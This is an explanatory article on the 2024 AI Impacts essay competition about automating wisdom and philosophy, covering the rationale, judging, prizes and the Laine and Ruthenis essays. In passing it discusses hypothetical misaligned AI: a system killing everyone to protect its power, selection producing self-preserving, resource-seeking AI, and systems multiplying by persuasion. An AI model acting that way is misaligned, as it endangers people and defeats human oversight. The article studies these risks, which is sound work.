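# The 2024 AI Impacts essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy

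## What the competition asked and how it was judged

The 2024 essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy offered prizes for writing about how AI systems might come to do the kind of thinking that avoids large mistakes and the kind that philosophers do. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised it with AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California. AI Impacts' blog index dates the announcement to 15 April 2024 and the results to 28 October. Entries closed on 14 July. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the competition received ninety entries, only one of which was obviously just the work of a large language model. Fourteen entries shared $25,000 in prizes.

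AI Impacts mostly does forecasting. By its own account, it began in 2014, when Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it as an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument. It turned to AI risk once they saw how little research on the subject existed. Grace (2022) described part of its work as a public collection of provisional answers to questions, some very large and some small, about where AI is heading. It also surveys AI researchers about what they expect. Pillay (2024), writing in TIME, called its latest survey, of more than 2,700 people, the largest of its kind. A contest about wisdom was a little outside this work, and the announcement included a note that its opinions were roughly those of the organisers and not an official position of AI Impacts.

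### Why the organisers thought it mattered

Cotton-Barratt argued for the competition in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024), starting from the claim that, by default, people's choices determine the direction of the world. People base those choices on the best thinking they can get, and they choose better when they understand the issues and have good advice. Advanced AI will put them in many new situations, some with high stakes. How well they cope will depend partly on how much careful human thought goes into those situations. But human thought may not be enough, and AI is likely to automate more and more kinds of thinking anyway. At some point, the outcome will probably depend on how advanced, reliable and widespread automated thinking about new situations has become.

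The organisers saw this prediction as a reason to act because they worried that AI systems' capacity for wisdom or philosophy could fall behind their general ability. The order in which these abilities arrive would then matter a lot, so the organisers proposed the area as a target for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued for slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

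The earlier steps are hard to dispute. The argument could fail at the claim about the lag, because if systems automatically become wiser as they become more capable, there is much less reason to work on wisdom separately. The announcement contains no evidence for or against the claim. Cotton-Barratt made it tentatively ("it seems to us") and asked entrants to analyse it.

### What the organisers meant by wisdom and philosophy

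The organisers used "wisdom" to mean "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". Their standard example of something smart but unwise is a plan in which each step is clever and follows well from the last, but the plan as a whole loses sight of its purpose and ends up working against the original goal. A hospital charity, for instance, might hire fundraisers and then spend what they raise on hiring more fundraisers. The patients would get nothing, even though each hire would pay for itself and checking the steps one at a time would reveal no mistake.

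Wisdom in this sense also includes noticing a bad assumption built into an old ontology, meaning the set of basic concepts someone uses to divide up a subject and reason about it. Noticing such an assumption looks rather different from remembering what a plan was for, and the definition groups the two only because of what they prevent.

For the competition, philosophy meant trying to find answers by thinking things through when nobody can observe the answers. Cotton-Barratt considered this close to the academic sense of the word, but it is probably wider, since it also covers a strategist working out how an unprecedented crisis would unfold. The organisers treated philosophical thinking as an important part of the larger subject, because people make practical errors that rest on philosophical mistakes, but they were unsure whether they were dealing with one topic, two, or more. Both definitions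 began with "something like", and several of the winners substituted their own.

### Four threats

The announcement described four threats, one for each combination of who makes the error (people or AI systems) and the kind of error (practical judgement or philosophy).

The most familiar case is people doing things that are predictably unwise and that they later regret. When the stakes are high, a single such action could be very bad. Decisions about AI development are an example, since the people making them will have little experience to rely on. Automated advice they had reason to trust could make such errors rarer.

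Human philosophical errors affect decisions that rest on a philosophical view, even if the person deciding doesn't think of it that way. The organisers' example was the consciousness and rights of AI systems. They hoped automated philosophy would deepen understanding before people had to make the key decisions, so timing matters as much as the quality of the thinking.

Cotton-Barratt's extreme example of an unwise AI action was a system that kills everyone to protect its power and regrets it on reflection. With more wisdom, it might not have killed them. This assumes that the system's own goals would give it some reason for regret. A system with no concern for people would have nothing to regret, and greater wisdom in the competition's sense would mostly help it avoid large errors in pursuing what it wants. So wisdom protects people from an AI system that already cares, at some level, about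 the right things, though it is much less clear that it helps with a system that doesn't.

The last threat was AI philosophical errors. If superintelligent systems are in effect running the world, their stances on philosophical questions could have enormous consequences. The example was acausal trade, a disputed idea from decision theory in which two parties who cannot communicate or affect each other cooperate, each by reasoning about what the other would do. An AI system could make a huge mistake by engaging in acausal trade if the idea makes no sense, or by refusing to if it does. The organisers suggested that better understanding might lead people to build more philosophically competent AI, or help them agree on which parts of their thinking they should never hand over to AI systems.

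They declined to rank the four dangers because they had little confidence in their guesses about which was worst. They saw the breadth of the list as a reason to work on the subject, since the same work might help against several dangers at once, and perhaps against some that nobody had thought of.

### The capabilities objection

People who worry about AI risk tend to separate work that makes AI safer from work that makes it more powerful, and they are wary of funding the second. Teaching machines to plan and reason well sounds like the second. Cotton-Barratt's reply to this objection began "Maybe!" Wisdom and philosophy are capabilities, and doing them well probably requires systems considerably more advanced than those of 2024. But Cotton-Barratt again appealed to the lag. If the ability to automate wise action can fall behind the ability to automate smart action, then closing the gap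 is at least partly differential technological development.

This defence holds only if there is a way to raise wisdom more than other abilities. The organisers' suggested questions included how much various training and prompting methods help with wisdom and philosophy compared with other reasoning, which is what the defence needs to have measured. The worry came up again during the judging, when Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, guessed that a prizewinning proposal to strengthen one kind of reasoning in language models would advance dangerous capabilities more than its benefit to philosophy could justify.

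### Questions, rules and judges

The organisers grouped their suggested questions under four headings. "Automation of wisdom" asked what sort of good thinking is worth automating early, what its components are, and how one might measure it or detect thinking that is smart but not wise. "Automation of philosophy" was more empirical. It asked which kinds of philosophy language models do well or badly, how fast they are improving compared with other tasks, and whether there could be a "science of philosophy" that tests models on new questions while holding the right answers back. (That last suggestion sits awkwardly with a definition of philosophy on which nobody can observe the answers. A tester would need questions that people have already settled by argument, and would have to keep the models from having seen the result.)

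"Thinking ahead" covered the research that people will eventually need: which parts of it AI could do in time, which parts humans will have to do, and whether the problem might solve itself. "Ecosystems" covered which institutions should host such research, what incentives could push it towards less important questions, and what proofs, audits or track record would allow voters and officials to justifiably trust advice from an AI system.

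Entrants could submit any writing they had not published before 2024. It could be any length, though the organisers mainly had in mind essays of 500 to 5,000 words. Papers and websites were also allowed, as was a fictional business plan for a firm working on the problem. Entrants could use AI if they disclosed how. The judges were to consider whether an entry tackled an important part of the subject, had good analysis or valuable new ideas, was clear, succinct and suitably careful about its claims, and offered something they would be excited to see others build on. They were to judge the main prizes without knowing who the entrants were, as far as feasible. For the runner-up prizes, they could favour people early in their careers.

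Cotton-Barratt coordinated a panel of five judges. Andreas Stuhlmüller runs Elicit, a company that builds AI for high-quality reasoning, beginning with science. Nguyen works on long-term risks from AI, particularly the decision theories that AI systems might follow. Bradford Saad, a philosopher of mind then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, had been studying how future AI agents might cause catastrophes through philosophical errors, a risk nearly the same as the fourth threat the organisers described. David Manley teaches philosophy at the University of Michigan. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, withdrew from the formal judging because of timing problems.

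In the AI Impacts results post, Nguyen commented on all fourteen prizewinning entries, Saad on seven and Manley on three, while Stuhlmüller wrote only some closing remarks. Just over half of the ten runners-up have comments from only one judge. The comments are mostly about the essays as first submitted. The organisers passed the judges' feedback to the winners and let them revise before the announcement, so some of the faults the judges describe are no longer in the essays.

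### The prizes

The original plan had a first prize of $10,000, a second prize of $5,000, four prizes of $2,000 for the best entry in each category, and four runner-up prizes of $500. The actual awards were $7,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $3,000 for the top four entries and $500 for each of ten runners-up. The total stayed at $25,000, but the first prize fell from 40% of the total to 28%.

The judges agreed more about which entries belonged in the top four than about how to order them, so the organisers split $20,000 among the four in line with the judges' average views. They divided the remaining $5,000 in small amounts among other entries, because a good number of them seemed to deserve something. They dropped the category prizes because many entries fit more than one category and people disagreed about which.

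They also wanted to keep any promise that an entrant might reasonably have relied on, such as at least $2,000 for the best entry in each category. They could say they had kept that one, because the top four entries covered all four categories and each won at least $3,000. However, the original rules were slightly more generous, because they excluded the first- and second-prize winners from the four category awards. At least two of those $2,000 prizes would therefore have gone to entries outside the top four, which could get no more than $500 under the new schedule.

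The top prizes went to Rudolf Laine, Thane Ruthenis, Chris Leong and Gabriel Recchia.

| Prize | Winner | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | Rudolf Laine | *Wisdom, amortised optimisation, and AI* (in three parts) |
| $6,000 | Thane Ruthenis | *Towards the operationalization of philosophy & wisdom* |
| $4,000 | Chris Leong | *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* and *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* |
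| $3,000 | Gabriel Recchia | *Should we just be building more datasets?* |

### What the judges made of the field

Stuhlmüller's reaction after reading the entries was "Wow, this area really needs a lot of work". Stuhlmüller thought that work on the subject should ideally improve the concepts people use, be soundly reasoned, and connect to experiments, observations or things someone has built. The essays had on average between 1 and 1.5 of these three features. Stuhlmüller did not think the subject was to blame, because different essays had different features. Anyone could therefore develop one of the essays by working on the features it lacked.

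Stuhlmüller also said that the announcement posed excellent questions that none of the essays seemed to address directly, especially under "Thinking ahead" and "Ecosystems". One of the questions was how a society could come to trust an AI adviser for good reasons. His remark appears to conflict with the organisers' statement that the top four essays covered every category. Both can be true if an essay can belong to a category without answering its questions, but then covering every category means little.

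Before the competition, Saad expected large theoretical insights into automating philosophy to be extremely hard to find, and afterwards was more convinced of this. Saad had been mildly optimistic about narrower theory and practical work, and became more so. Saad's view of automating wisdom changed more. Saad had been somewhat sceptical that it was a fruitful line of research, but came to think that it held more useful theoretical work than expected and deserved at least some more effort, given how little anyone was doing.

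Laine and Ruthenis wrote the most theoretical of the top entries and won $13,000 of the $20,000, though Nguyen had reservations about both essays because such foundational work takes a long time to affect anything. The judges were rewarding the best essays they had received, not recommending what people should write next. For future work, Saad suggested that senior philosophers with experience across several fields, such as David Chalmers, Alan Hájek and Timothy Williamson, work with AI researchers on the big foundational questions about automating philosophy. Saad thought early-career philosophers and people from outside philosophy would do better with narrower or more applied problems.

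Saad thought many of these needed no theoretical breakthrough. People could look for ways to use existing tools in philosophical reasoning, build datasets and tests for such reasoning in AI systems, and improve how information moves around academic philosophy. They could run experiments on how well current systems reason about philosophy, and build small, convincing demonstrations of the philosophical failures that might lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. Saad also wanted more surveys of the pros and cons of rival approaches to making AI wise, and wanted someone to try a few of them. Saad was not confident the results would be useful, but thought the attempts would at least give some evidence about whether to continue.

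## Rudolf Laine: wisdom as the use of past experience

Rudolf Laine, who won the largest prize, used an idea from machine learning to argue that much of wisdom consists of applying the results of past effort, whereas intelligence means working out an answer afresh. The three parts began as one long essay, which Laine split during revisions, as he explained on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name L Rudolf L. In the comments that AI Impacts published, Saad was persuaded that the idea explains much of the difference between intelligence and wisdom. Nguyen found no big original idea in the essay but trusted Laine, who nearly always answered, or at least admitted, each objection a few paragraphs after it came to Nguyen's mind.

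### Search and memory

The idea comes from *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization* (2022), which Beren wrote as part of work at the AI safety company Conjecture. Direct optimisation means searching through alternatives when a problem arises, while amortised optimisation means solving the problem by applying the stored results of past data, trials and computation.

A chess program that uses direct optimisation needs only the rules. Before each move it builds a tree of possible continuations, compares where they lead and picks the best move it has found. With more time or a faster computer, it looks further ahead and plays better. A network trained on past games needs very little computation for each move, because its developers have already adjusted it over millions of games to go straight from a position to a good move. The training takes a lot of computation, and "amortised" refers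 to spreading that computation over all the later moves.

Laine also put the distinction in symbols. Faced with a situation x, a direct optimiser returns

f(x) = argmax_y R(x, y),

which is the action y with the highest estimated reward R among all the actions it can consider. An amortised optimiser returns f(x) = g_φ(x), where g is a function whose parameters φ fit past examples. This needn't be a neural network. A table of what has worked best in each situation would do.

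With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one would only find the best summary of its data. Beren's example is a language model trained on the internet of 2022 and asked for a textbook from 2100. The data contains no such book, so fitting the data more closely only brings the answer closer to what people in 2022 would have guessed.

Most good systems combine the two. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, uses trained networks to guide a search. People also combine them, acting on habit when a task is familiar or they are tired, and planning when something is new and they care about it.

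### Arrows and manioc

Laine started from a list of what people associate with intelligence (youth, speed, novelty and arguments that others can check) and with wisdom (age, distilled experience, learning from elders and judgements that are hard to explain). Most of these contrasts match Beren's distinction well. For instance, speed helps with a search, while relying on precedent requires a large stock of examples, which can come from other people's lives.

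The Fuegians, an indigenous people of South America, make an arrow in fourteen steps, with seven tools and six materials. No single person could have invented the method, and each generation learns it from its elders. Laine's other main example is manioc, a starchy root that slowly poisons people who eat it without elaborate preparation. To a sceptic who tried just boiling it, the quick method would seem to work equally well. The sceptic might teach it to friends, and would fall ill twenty years later without connecting the illness to the manioc. Both examples come from Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution, the process in which people copy successful habits and gradually change them.

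Laine used the term "optimised artefact" for anything too well suited to its purpose to be an accident, such as the tissue that carries water up a tree, or many decisions, plans and ideas. The same artefact can come from search (direct optimisation) or from stored experience (amortised optimisation), depending on its history. A sorting program comes mostly from direct optimisation if its author had never seen one before, and mostly from amortised optimisation if the author remembered it from a textbook. Laine defined a wise person as someone "good at using existing optimised artefacts when creating new optimised artefacts".

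Using past results well requires judgement about where they came from. Results from people who shared your aims are often worth reusing, and Laine gave the example of moral philosophy. An enemy's aircraft designs can also be useful, because the enemy was trying hard to make them work. For things that have been through a selection process, such as products in a market, Laine asked whether the useful ones would be the ones to survive. Even if they would, the world may have changed since. Laine left out some other senses of wisdom, including the ability to live a fulfilling life, and stressed that a person who is wise in Laine's sense need not be good.

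### Why large plans need stored experience

The competition defined wisdom in terms of avoiding large errors. Laine argued that experience helps with this more than search does, because the number of possible plans grows too fast for search as steps are added. A planner with ten options at each of twelve steps has a trillion plans to compare, and a thirteenth step makes it ten trillion.

One solution is to ignore most of the tree. AlphaGo does this with two trained networks. One selects moves worth exploring, and the other estimates the chance of winning from a given position, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end. The other solution is to plan in bigger pieces. Governments working out a national strategy think about allies, fronts and economies, and leave individual divisions to someone else. They then need to know how an alliance or an economy behaves, which they can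 learn from history or model from what they know about people, economics and war. Laine thought good modelling also relied heavily on stored experience, but expressed some confusion about where modelling skill comes from.

This is a good explanation of why experienced strategists blunder less in familiar kinds of conflict. It is less helpful for the new situations the organisers had in mind. Laine agreed that transformative AI has few good historical parallels, so people planning for it will have to rely mostly on models. He was less sure about this than about any other part of the account.

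### The growth model

In the second essay, Laine asked how the balance between search and stored experience shifts when the world changes faster. In the pre-industrial world, little changed from one generation to the next, so it made sense to ask your grandparents for advice. Now parents ask their children for help with technology.

Let d(t) be the amount of direct problem-solving going on at time t, and let w(t − s) be the share of results from an earlier time s that are still relevant. The stock of usable results is then

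A(t) = ∫ d(s) w(t − s) ds,

added up over all times s before t. The ratio r = A/d compares this stock with current effort. Its absolute size means nothing, but when r rises, relying on precedent becomes a better bet, and when it falls, thinking afresh does.

Suppose effort grows at a rate g and old results lose relevance at a rate k. The integral then comes to d(t)/(g + k), so r = 1/(g + k). If k is 5% a year, r is about 14 when effort grows by 2% a year and 4 when it grows by 20%. If growth jumped from 2% to 20%, r would fall gradually, with the gap between r and its new level halving roughly every three years.

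Laine considered three patterns of growth and three patterns of forgetting. With the formula above, r has these long-run values:

| | Constant effort | Polynomial growth (such as t²) | Exponential growth at rate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | keeps rising with time | keeps rising with time | 1/g |
| Nothing older than T counts | T | T | (1 − e^(−gT))/g |
| Exponential decay at rate k | 1/k | 1/k | 1/(g + k) |

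None of these values is zero. Laine concluded from this pattern that direct optimisation is very unlikely to make stored experience irrelevant, even if AI greatly speeds up growth.

Laine's results differ from the table in one case. He wrote that r keeps growing when effort grows polynomially and relevance decays exponentially. On the definitions used here, the stock keeps growing, but effort grows just as fast in the long run, so r settles at 1/k. Laine's explanation also seems to imply that r is constant, since he noted that very old results count for almost nothing and the stock mostly reflects recent effort. He may have been describing the stock rather than the ratio, or using a slightly different decay function. His broader conclusion doesn't depend on this case.

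A rising growth rate would matter more, because the ratio would then fall towards zero. This happens in some accounts of an intelligence explosion, where AI systems improve AI research, which produces better systems faster and faster. Laine did say that the model is less useful just after a very fast takeoff, a sudden leap in what AI can do.

The balance is also different for a single person or country than for the world as a whole. An actor with a share f of the world's thinking, but access to most of its results, has a ratio of r/f. A small country can set up a central bank because successful countries have one, without repeating the reasoning or the failures that led to it. Laine thought large organisations should be better able to think for themselves, but that they mostly aren't, because people in them can't share thoughts quickly enough. AI systems may not have this limitation, in which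 case the biggest companies could start to out-think start-ups.

Beren (2026) returned to the question in *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* with Laine's essays in mind, and expected stored results to become increasingly dominant. Beren compared them to capital. A civilisation builds up a stock of knowledge and has to maintain it as formats change, links break and people forget how to read old material. In the Solow–Swan model of economic growth, growth stops when maintaining existing capital uses up all investment. Better technology reduces the upkeep needed and lets the stock grow again.

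In Laine's terms, Beren expects k to fall. How much this raises r depends on how fast effort grows. If effort grows at 2% a year, cutting k from 5% to 1% raises r from about 14 to 33. At 20% growth, the same cut only raises r from 4 to just under 5. Beren also pictured solved problems as the volume of a sphere and new work as its surface, so that the solved part grows faster than the frontier. If the radius grows steadily, this is the table's case of polynomial growth with no forgetting. The prediction that original thinking will become vanishingly rare therefore seems to hold only if growth eventually slows. Beren called the whole argument speculative.

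### Language models and search

Laine wrote in 2024 that language models were products of amortised optimisation and were not known to do much search when answering. Almost all the work happened in training. With the computation rumoured to have gone into training GPT-4, the model could have produced about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Laine compared this with the 300,000 words a person could say in the working time of a sixteen-year education. (That looks like a slip. At a normal speaking speed, the number would be in the hundreds of millions.)

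The description is now out of date. Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer and can try an approach, check it and start again. This is at least partly direct optimisation, since the model spends more computation on a problem when it arises. Laine had allowed for this, noting that people could prompt a model to list possible actions and evaluate them. Beren had earlier described "chain of thought" prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step, as a very basic kind of planning.

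Language models still rely heavily on stored experience. When developers train a model on reasoning that led to good answers, the results of past searches become habits that it can apply with little computation. In 2026, Beren still called language models "perhaps the ultimate amortisation machines" because they make it easy to find existing knowledge and fit it to a new problem.

### What Laine expected AI to change

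Laine thought AI might weaken human cultural evolution. People copy whoever seems successful, often without knowing which habits made the difference. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant women from eating sharks, which contain chemicals that increase the risk of birth defects, although the people who followed the taboos didn't know this. In a less useful case, mathematicians are said to have started touching walls as they walked because the great Paul Erdős did. Copying works best when the other person has roughly the same goals and abilities as you, and an AI system may differ in both. And if AI takes over most of science, people will have less reason to imitate great scientists.

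AI systems themselves could be very good at cultural evolution. Once a system has learned a task, its owner can copy it, so copies of the best system could quickly make up most of the AI workforce for that task. Good prompts already spread fast. Over time, selection could produce habits that no developer or AI system devised. Laine therefore wanted people to be careful about what leads to more copies of an AI system being run, and in particular to make it hard for a system to multiply by persuading people or seeking influence.

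The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will make AI systems selfish, giving them drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. Maria Avramidou, one of the runners-up, used examples from evolution to argue that selfish values are not inevitable, and that a system's environment and incentives affect how its values drift. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, also found Hendrycks's argument unconvincing as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Nguyen thought Avramidou was right to draw attention to value drift, but was not persuaded that the evolutionary examples had any bearing on AI, and wanted an analysis of how far the analogy holds, perhaps separately for training and for the period after release. Laine's concern about copying suggests that such an analysis could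 start with what leads a system to be copied. Selection favours usefulness, at least as companies see it, if they run more copies of whatever does useful work, but it also favours persuasiveness if a system can win itself more copies that way.

Laine was more hopeful about scenario planning. War games and similar exercises can reveal options that nobody had considered, but they take a lot of skilled people's time. Language models can play governments or companies, so the exercises would take much less of that time. This would help most where there is little history to learn from, so it partly fills the gap in Laine's account of planning.

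In the third essay, Laine also warned about wrong paradigms, the basic frameworks in which scientists pose their questions. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept having to add epicycles, small circles on top of the planets' main orbits, to make their theory fit. If an AI assistant had added them in the background, the theory might have lasted longer, because nobody would have been annoyed by the extra work and perhaps nobody would have noticed the misfit. Laine thought language models were bad at finding new paradigms, and noted that none had yet supplied the main idea of even a decent research paper, though that has since happened. Someone also has to care that the old framework is ugly, so Laine suggested keeping simplicity and elegance as values in science and somehow passing them on to AI systems.

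### The case against wise AI

In *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, Oscar Delaney (2024) associated wisdom with intuition rather than search, as Laine did, and thought this was a reason not to build wisdom into AI yet. Delaney rejected the competition's definition of wisdom as avoiding large errors, because that is part of any good thinking, and proposed "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics" instead. In AlphaGo, this ability corresponds to the network that picks out promising moves without searching, while the slow search through continuations is closer to being smart or systematic.

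Delaney's next premise was that people and machines can easily report an intuition but can't easily justify it. Someone may be sure that a stranger is suspicious without knowing why. If pressed, they may give reasons, but often those aren't what led them to the view.

The last premise concerns trust in early advanced AI systems, which may have better intuitions than people, but not so much better that people should simply defer to them. Even a vastly superior system might have the wrong goals. So people need legible reasoning, whose steps another person can check, and intuition doesn't provide it. Delaney concluded that developers should first build systems that reason carefully and report their reasoning truthfully, while people continue to rely on their own moral intuitions. These systems should resemble Peter Singer, the philosopher who works out in checkable steps what common moral beliefs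 imply, rather than the Dalai Lama, whose insights may be wise but are harder to verify. Wiser systems could come later, once people have good reason to trust them.

A critic might object to separating the two skills so cleanly, since in Delaney's own example AlphaGo's search would be hopeless without the network's intuitions.

A careful AI system would likewise need to judge which arguments are worth developing. People could check every step of the argument it presented and still not know why it chose that argument over the others.

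Nguyen liked that Delaney questioned the premise of the competition, but wanted the essay to ask what the organisers found appealing about wisdom and whether some part of it would be worth promoting in AI anyway. Avoiding large errors is an obvious candidate, but Delaney's new definition excludes it from the start.

A reader who commented on Delaney's essay applied the argument to language models. The reader thought developers should improve the reasoning that models write out rather than the quick judgements they make internally. Written reasoning lets people check how a model reached its answer only to the extent that it reflects what the model actually did.

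David Manley advised people who read Laine's essay to read Delaney's too, as a counterweight. His comments, in the AI Impacts results post, were about Laine's original essay, which made a bolder claim about how closely wisdom and amortised optimisation are connected. Manley said that following tradition is only sometimes wise. One arrow-maker might copy a traditional method knowing that it reflects generations of success and that a new design would probably be worse. Another might copy it out of superstition, and would copy harmful customs just as faithfully. Since both rely equally on stored experience, Manley thought the first was wise because of clear reasoning about when to trust tradition, which belongs on the intelligence side of Laine's list. Many ideas also survive because they spread easily, without benefiting the people who hold them.

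Laine's published essays partly answer this objection. They include a test for this kind of idea, which is whether the useful thing would be the one that survived. Laine also accepted that using past results well normally takes good judgement about their history and relevance, especially when the world is changing fast. But he defended the villager who prepares manioc the long way because everyone always has. Suppose the most successful people in the village follow tradition closely, and the villager has never heard of anyone who did better by ignoring it. That is evidence for following tradition, and Laine thought it too strict to demand that the villager also understand why such evidence counts.

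This shows that the villager can be reasonable, but the same evidence would equally support a harmful custom in the village. Someone taking advice from an AI system that can't explain itself would similarly have only its track record to go on. A track record can be good evidence when the system gives the same kind of advice often and people soon find out whether it was right. Large, rare decisions don't produce such a record, so Delaney and Manley's demand for reasoning that people can check is hardest to dismiss in those cases.

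## Thane Ruthenis: formal definitions of philosophy and wisdom

Thane Ruthenis won the second-largest prize. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* offered semi-formal definitions of philosophy and wisdom, and argued that any truly general AI would be good at both. Ruthenis thought that philosophical reasoning consists of finding a new set of basic concepts. Laine doubted that language models would help much with a similar task, replacing a wrong paradigm. In comments that AI Impacts published, Saad and Nguyen both urged readers to treat Ruthenis's essay as food for thought and to read it very critically.

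### Why Ruthenis wanted definitions

Physics was once natural philosophy, and economics grew out of moral philosophy. While a subject is still confusing, anyone who works on it has to know a bit about everything. Once somebody finds concepts that separate it from the rest of the world, newcomers can learn it on its own. More people join, funding grows and progress speeds up. This account would explain why solved problems stop counting as philosophy.

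Ruthenis wanted the same thing to happen to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy itself works. Nobody can yet break a philosophical project into standard steps or measure whether it has succeeded. Philosophers therefore struggle to delegate parts of their work, and funders can't easily see what they would be paying for. AI developers also don't know what to train a model to do or how to grade the results.

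### Finding new concepts

Ruthenis defined philosophical reasoning as deriving a new ontology for some part of the world. A good ontology has far fewer parts than a full description, allows fairly accurate predictions, and works for nearly everything in its domain. For example, chemists describe their domain in terms of atoms, molecules and reactions, and economists use agents, resources and trades.

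Phlogiston is the standard example of a failed one. Chemists once explained burning as the release of this substance. This explanation worked for materials that lose weight when they burn, but metals gain weight, so in metals phlogiston had to have negative mass. Chemists kept adjusting the theory after each experiment and almost never used it to predict a result.

To make the idea precise, Ruthenis borrowed a condition from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Let L_1, L_2 and so on be the parts of a system, such as patches of a spinning gear, or examples of a kind, such as individual trees. Let H be a high-level variable, such as the gear's speed and material, or what trees have in common. H is a natural latent if knowing it makes the parts or examples approximately independent of one another:

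P(L_i | the other L's, H) = P(L_i | H).

For example, H could be the bias of a coin and the L's its tosses. The coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the two are equally likely. Before any toss, the chance of heads is 0.5. If the first toss comes up heads, there is a 90% chance that the bias is 0.9, so the chance of a second head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But if you already know that the bias is 0.9, the second toss has a 0.9 chance of heads whatever happened on the first.

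The equation alone is too easy to satisfy. A complete record of every toss would work as H, because no toss could then add anything about another. Ruthenis's requirement that an ontology be compact rules this out, as does the requirement in Wentworth's full definition that people could still work out H if any one part were missing.

Much difficult thinking uses an H that people already have. Engineers go "down" from it when they turn the specification of a nuclear reactor into instructions for manufacturers. Analysts go "up" when they estimate how a fault in the reactor would affect nuclear policy around the world. Ruthenis counted neither as philosophical. Philosophical reasoning means finding H, by trying many ways of dividing up the examples until one works. People must have shortcuts for this, because trying divisions at random would take too long, but nobody knows what they are. Philosophy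 as an academic subject is the special case where what is divided up is the whole world.

Manley thought Ruthenis's definition described one characteristic thing philosophers do, which other theorists do too. Physicists, for example, are doing physics when they argue about whether strings are among its basic objects. For Manley, the philosophy of physics begins where no possible observation could decide between rival ontologies, which is close to the competition's own definition of philosophy. Saad also thought Ruthenis had captured only a narrow aspect of philosophy. An argument that rich people should give more to the poor, for instance, may not need any new concepts.

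Manley also objected to the mathematics. Many incompatible detailed descriptions fit the word "tree", such as "a tree with exactly 10,000 leaves" and "a tree with exactly 10,001 leaves". If the L's are such descriptions, learning that one is true reduces the probability of the others to zero, so they aren't independent. The published essay seems to avoid this problem because its L's are either parts of one object or separate examples, and two separate trees can have different numbers of leaves.

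Nguyen complained that Ruthenis confidently stated many conclusions that didn't follow from the earlier arguments. The editors noted that Ruthenis had revised the essay to address some of this, but the complaint still applies in places. Ruthenis took disagreement about H, such as that between competing schools of psychology, as a sign that nobody had found the right one. But people can also disagree because some of them are wrong. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston until he died in 1804, long after Antoine Lavoisier had explained burning by oxygen.

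### Wisdom about one's own thinking

Suppose you are enjoying a book at one in the morning and have an early appointment. One more chapter will take fifteen minutes, which will hardly affect how you feel tomorrow. The same is true at 1:15. If you read on every time for this reason, you will still be reading at 6:40, more than twenty chapters later. In the same situation a week later, a wise person remembers that night, distrusts the estimate that one more chapter will hardly matter, and goes to bed.

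In Ruthenis's notation, causes X produce effects Y. Ordinary thinking works backwards, from an effect that someone wants or observes to its causes, so a rule of thought has the form Y → X. Wisdom takes the rule itself as its input and predicts what happens to someone who relies on it:

(Y → X) → Y.

Here, Y is how rested you will be, X is when you stop reading, and the rule is that reading for another fifteen minutes is always fine. The wise prediction is that people who follow this rule get almost no sleep. The organisers' example of clever steps that add up to a self-defeating plan has the same structure.

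People can make this prediction without experience. Suppose someone offers a pacifist a million dollars for each pill that makes the pacifist 1% more willing to kill. Ten pills may seem harmless, and the money could do a lot of good. But after ten pills, the pacifist will be 10% more willing to kill and may see nothing wrong with going to 20%. The pacifist can work this out before taking any. Like Laine, Ruthenis thought people mostly store wisdom in habits and norms, but he also thought they could derive it from scratch with enough effort. Manley considered Ruthenis's analysis finer than Laine's because it helps explain why some products of amortised optimisation aren't wise and some wise thinking isn't stored.

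Ruthenis was less sure how the formula should apply to beliefs than to plans. The formula also doesn't specify how far to follow a regress of wiser and wiser rules. For example, "the market knows better than I do" is usually a wise rule, but an even wiser investor knows when to ignore it.

Analytic philosophers often require more of wisdom than this. Stephen Grimm argued that a wise person knows what is good or important for living well, and Robert Nozick tied wisdom to understanding what matters in life. A careful fraudster whose plans never backfire could be wise in Ruthenis's sense but not in theirs. Nguyen wanted the essay to engage more with existing literature, which would have made this difference clearer.

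### Would any general AI become wise?

Ruthenis answered with "a clear 'yes'", arguing that good concepts save computation by letting a system divide the world into parts it can think about separately. Any efficient system with limited computing power would therefore learn to find them. Wisdom makes plans more likely to succeed, so a system planning far ahead would have reason to develop it too. A superhuman system could work out wise rules faster than people, with little or no practical experience.

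This offers limited reassurance to anyone who shares the worry in Cotton-Barratt's announcement that wisdom might lag behind other abilities. Ruthenis defined a general AI as one that can discover new abstractions in any environment that has them, so a system that can't do philosophy in this sense is not general, whatever else it can do. Ruthenis expected such systems to be "mundane" tools that probably posed no existential risk except through misuse. The reassurance depends mostly on that assumption, because a system could fall short of the definition and still advise governments or speed up AI research.

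People are also a counterexample of sorts, since they can found new sciences and would clearly benefit from being wiser, but still do things like read until 6:40. Ruthenis's claim is most plausible for superintelligent systems, but many of the decisions the organisers worried about may come before such systems exist.

There is some evidence that philosophical judgement improves with general ability. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments (2026)* compares language models' ratings of arguments with those of a human judge, Emery Cooper. Newer models were typically closer to Cooper's ratings than older ones from the same company, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But philosophical judgement could still be improving more slowly than coding or mathematics, which a ranking of models wouldn't show.

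### The trouble with obedience

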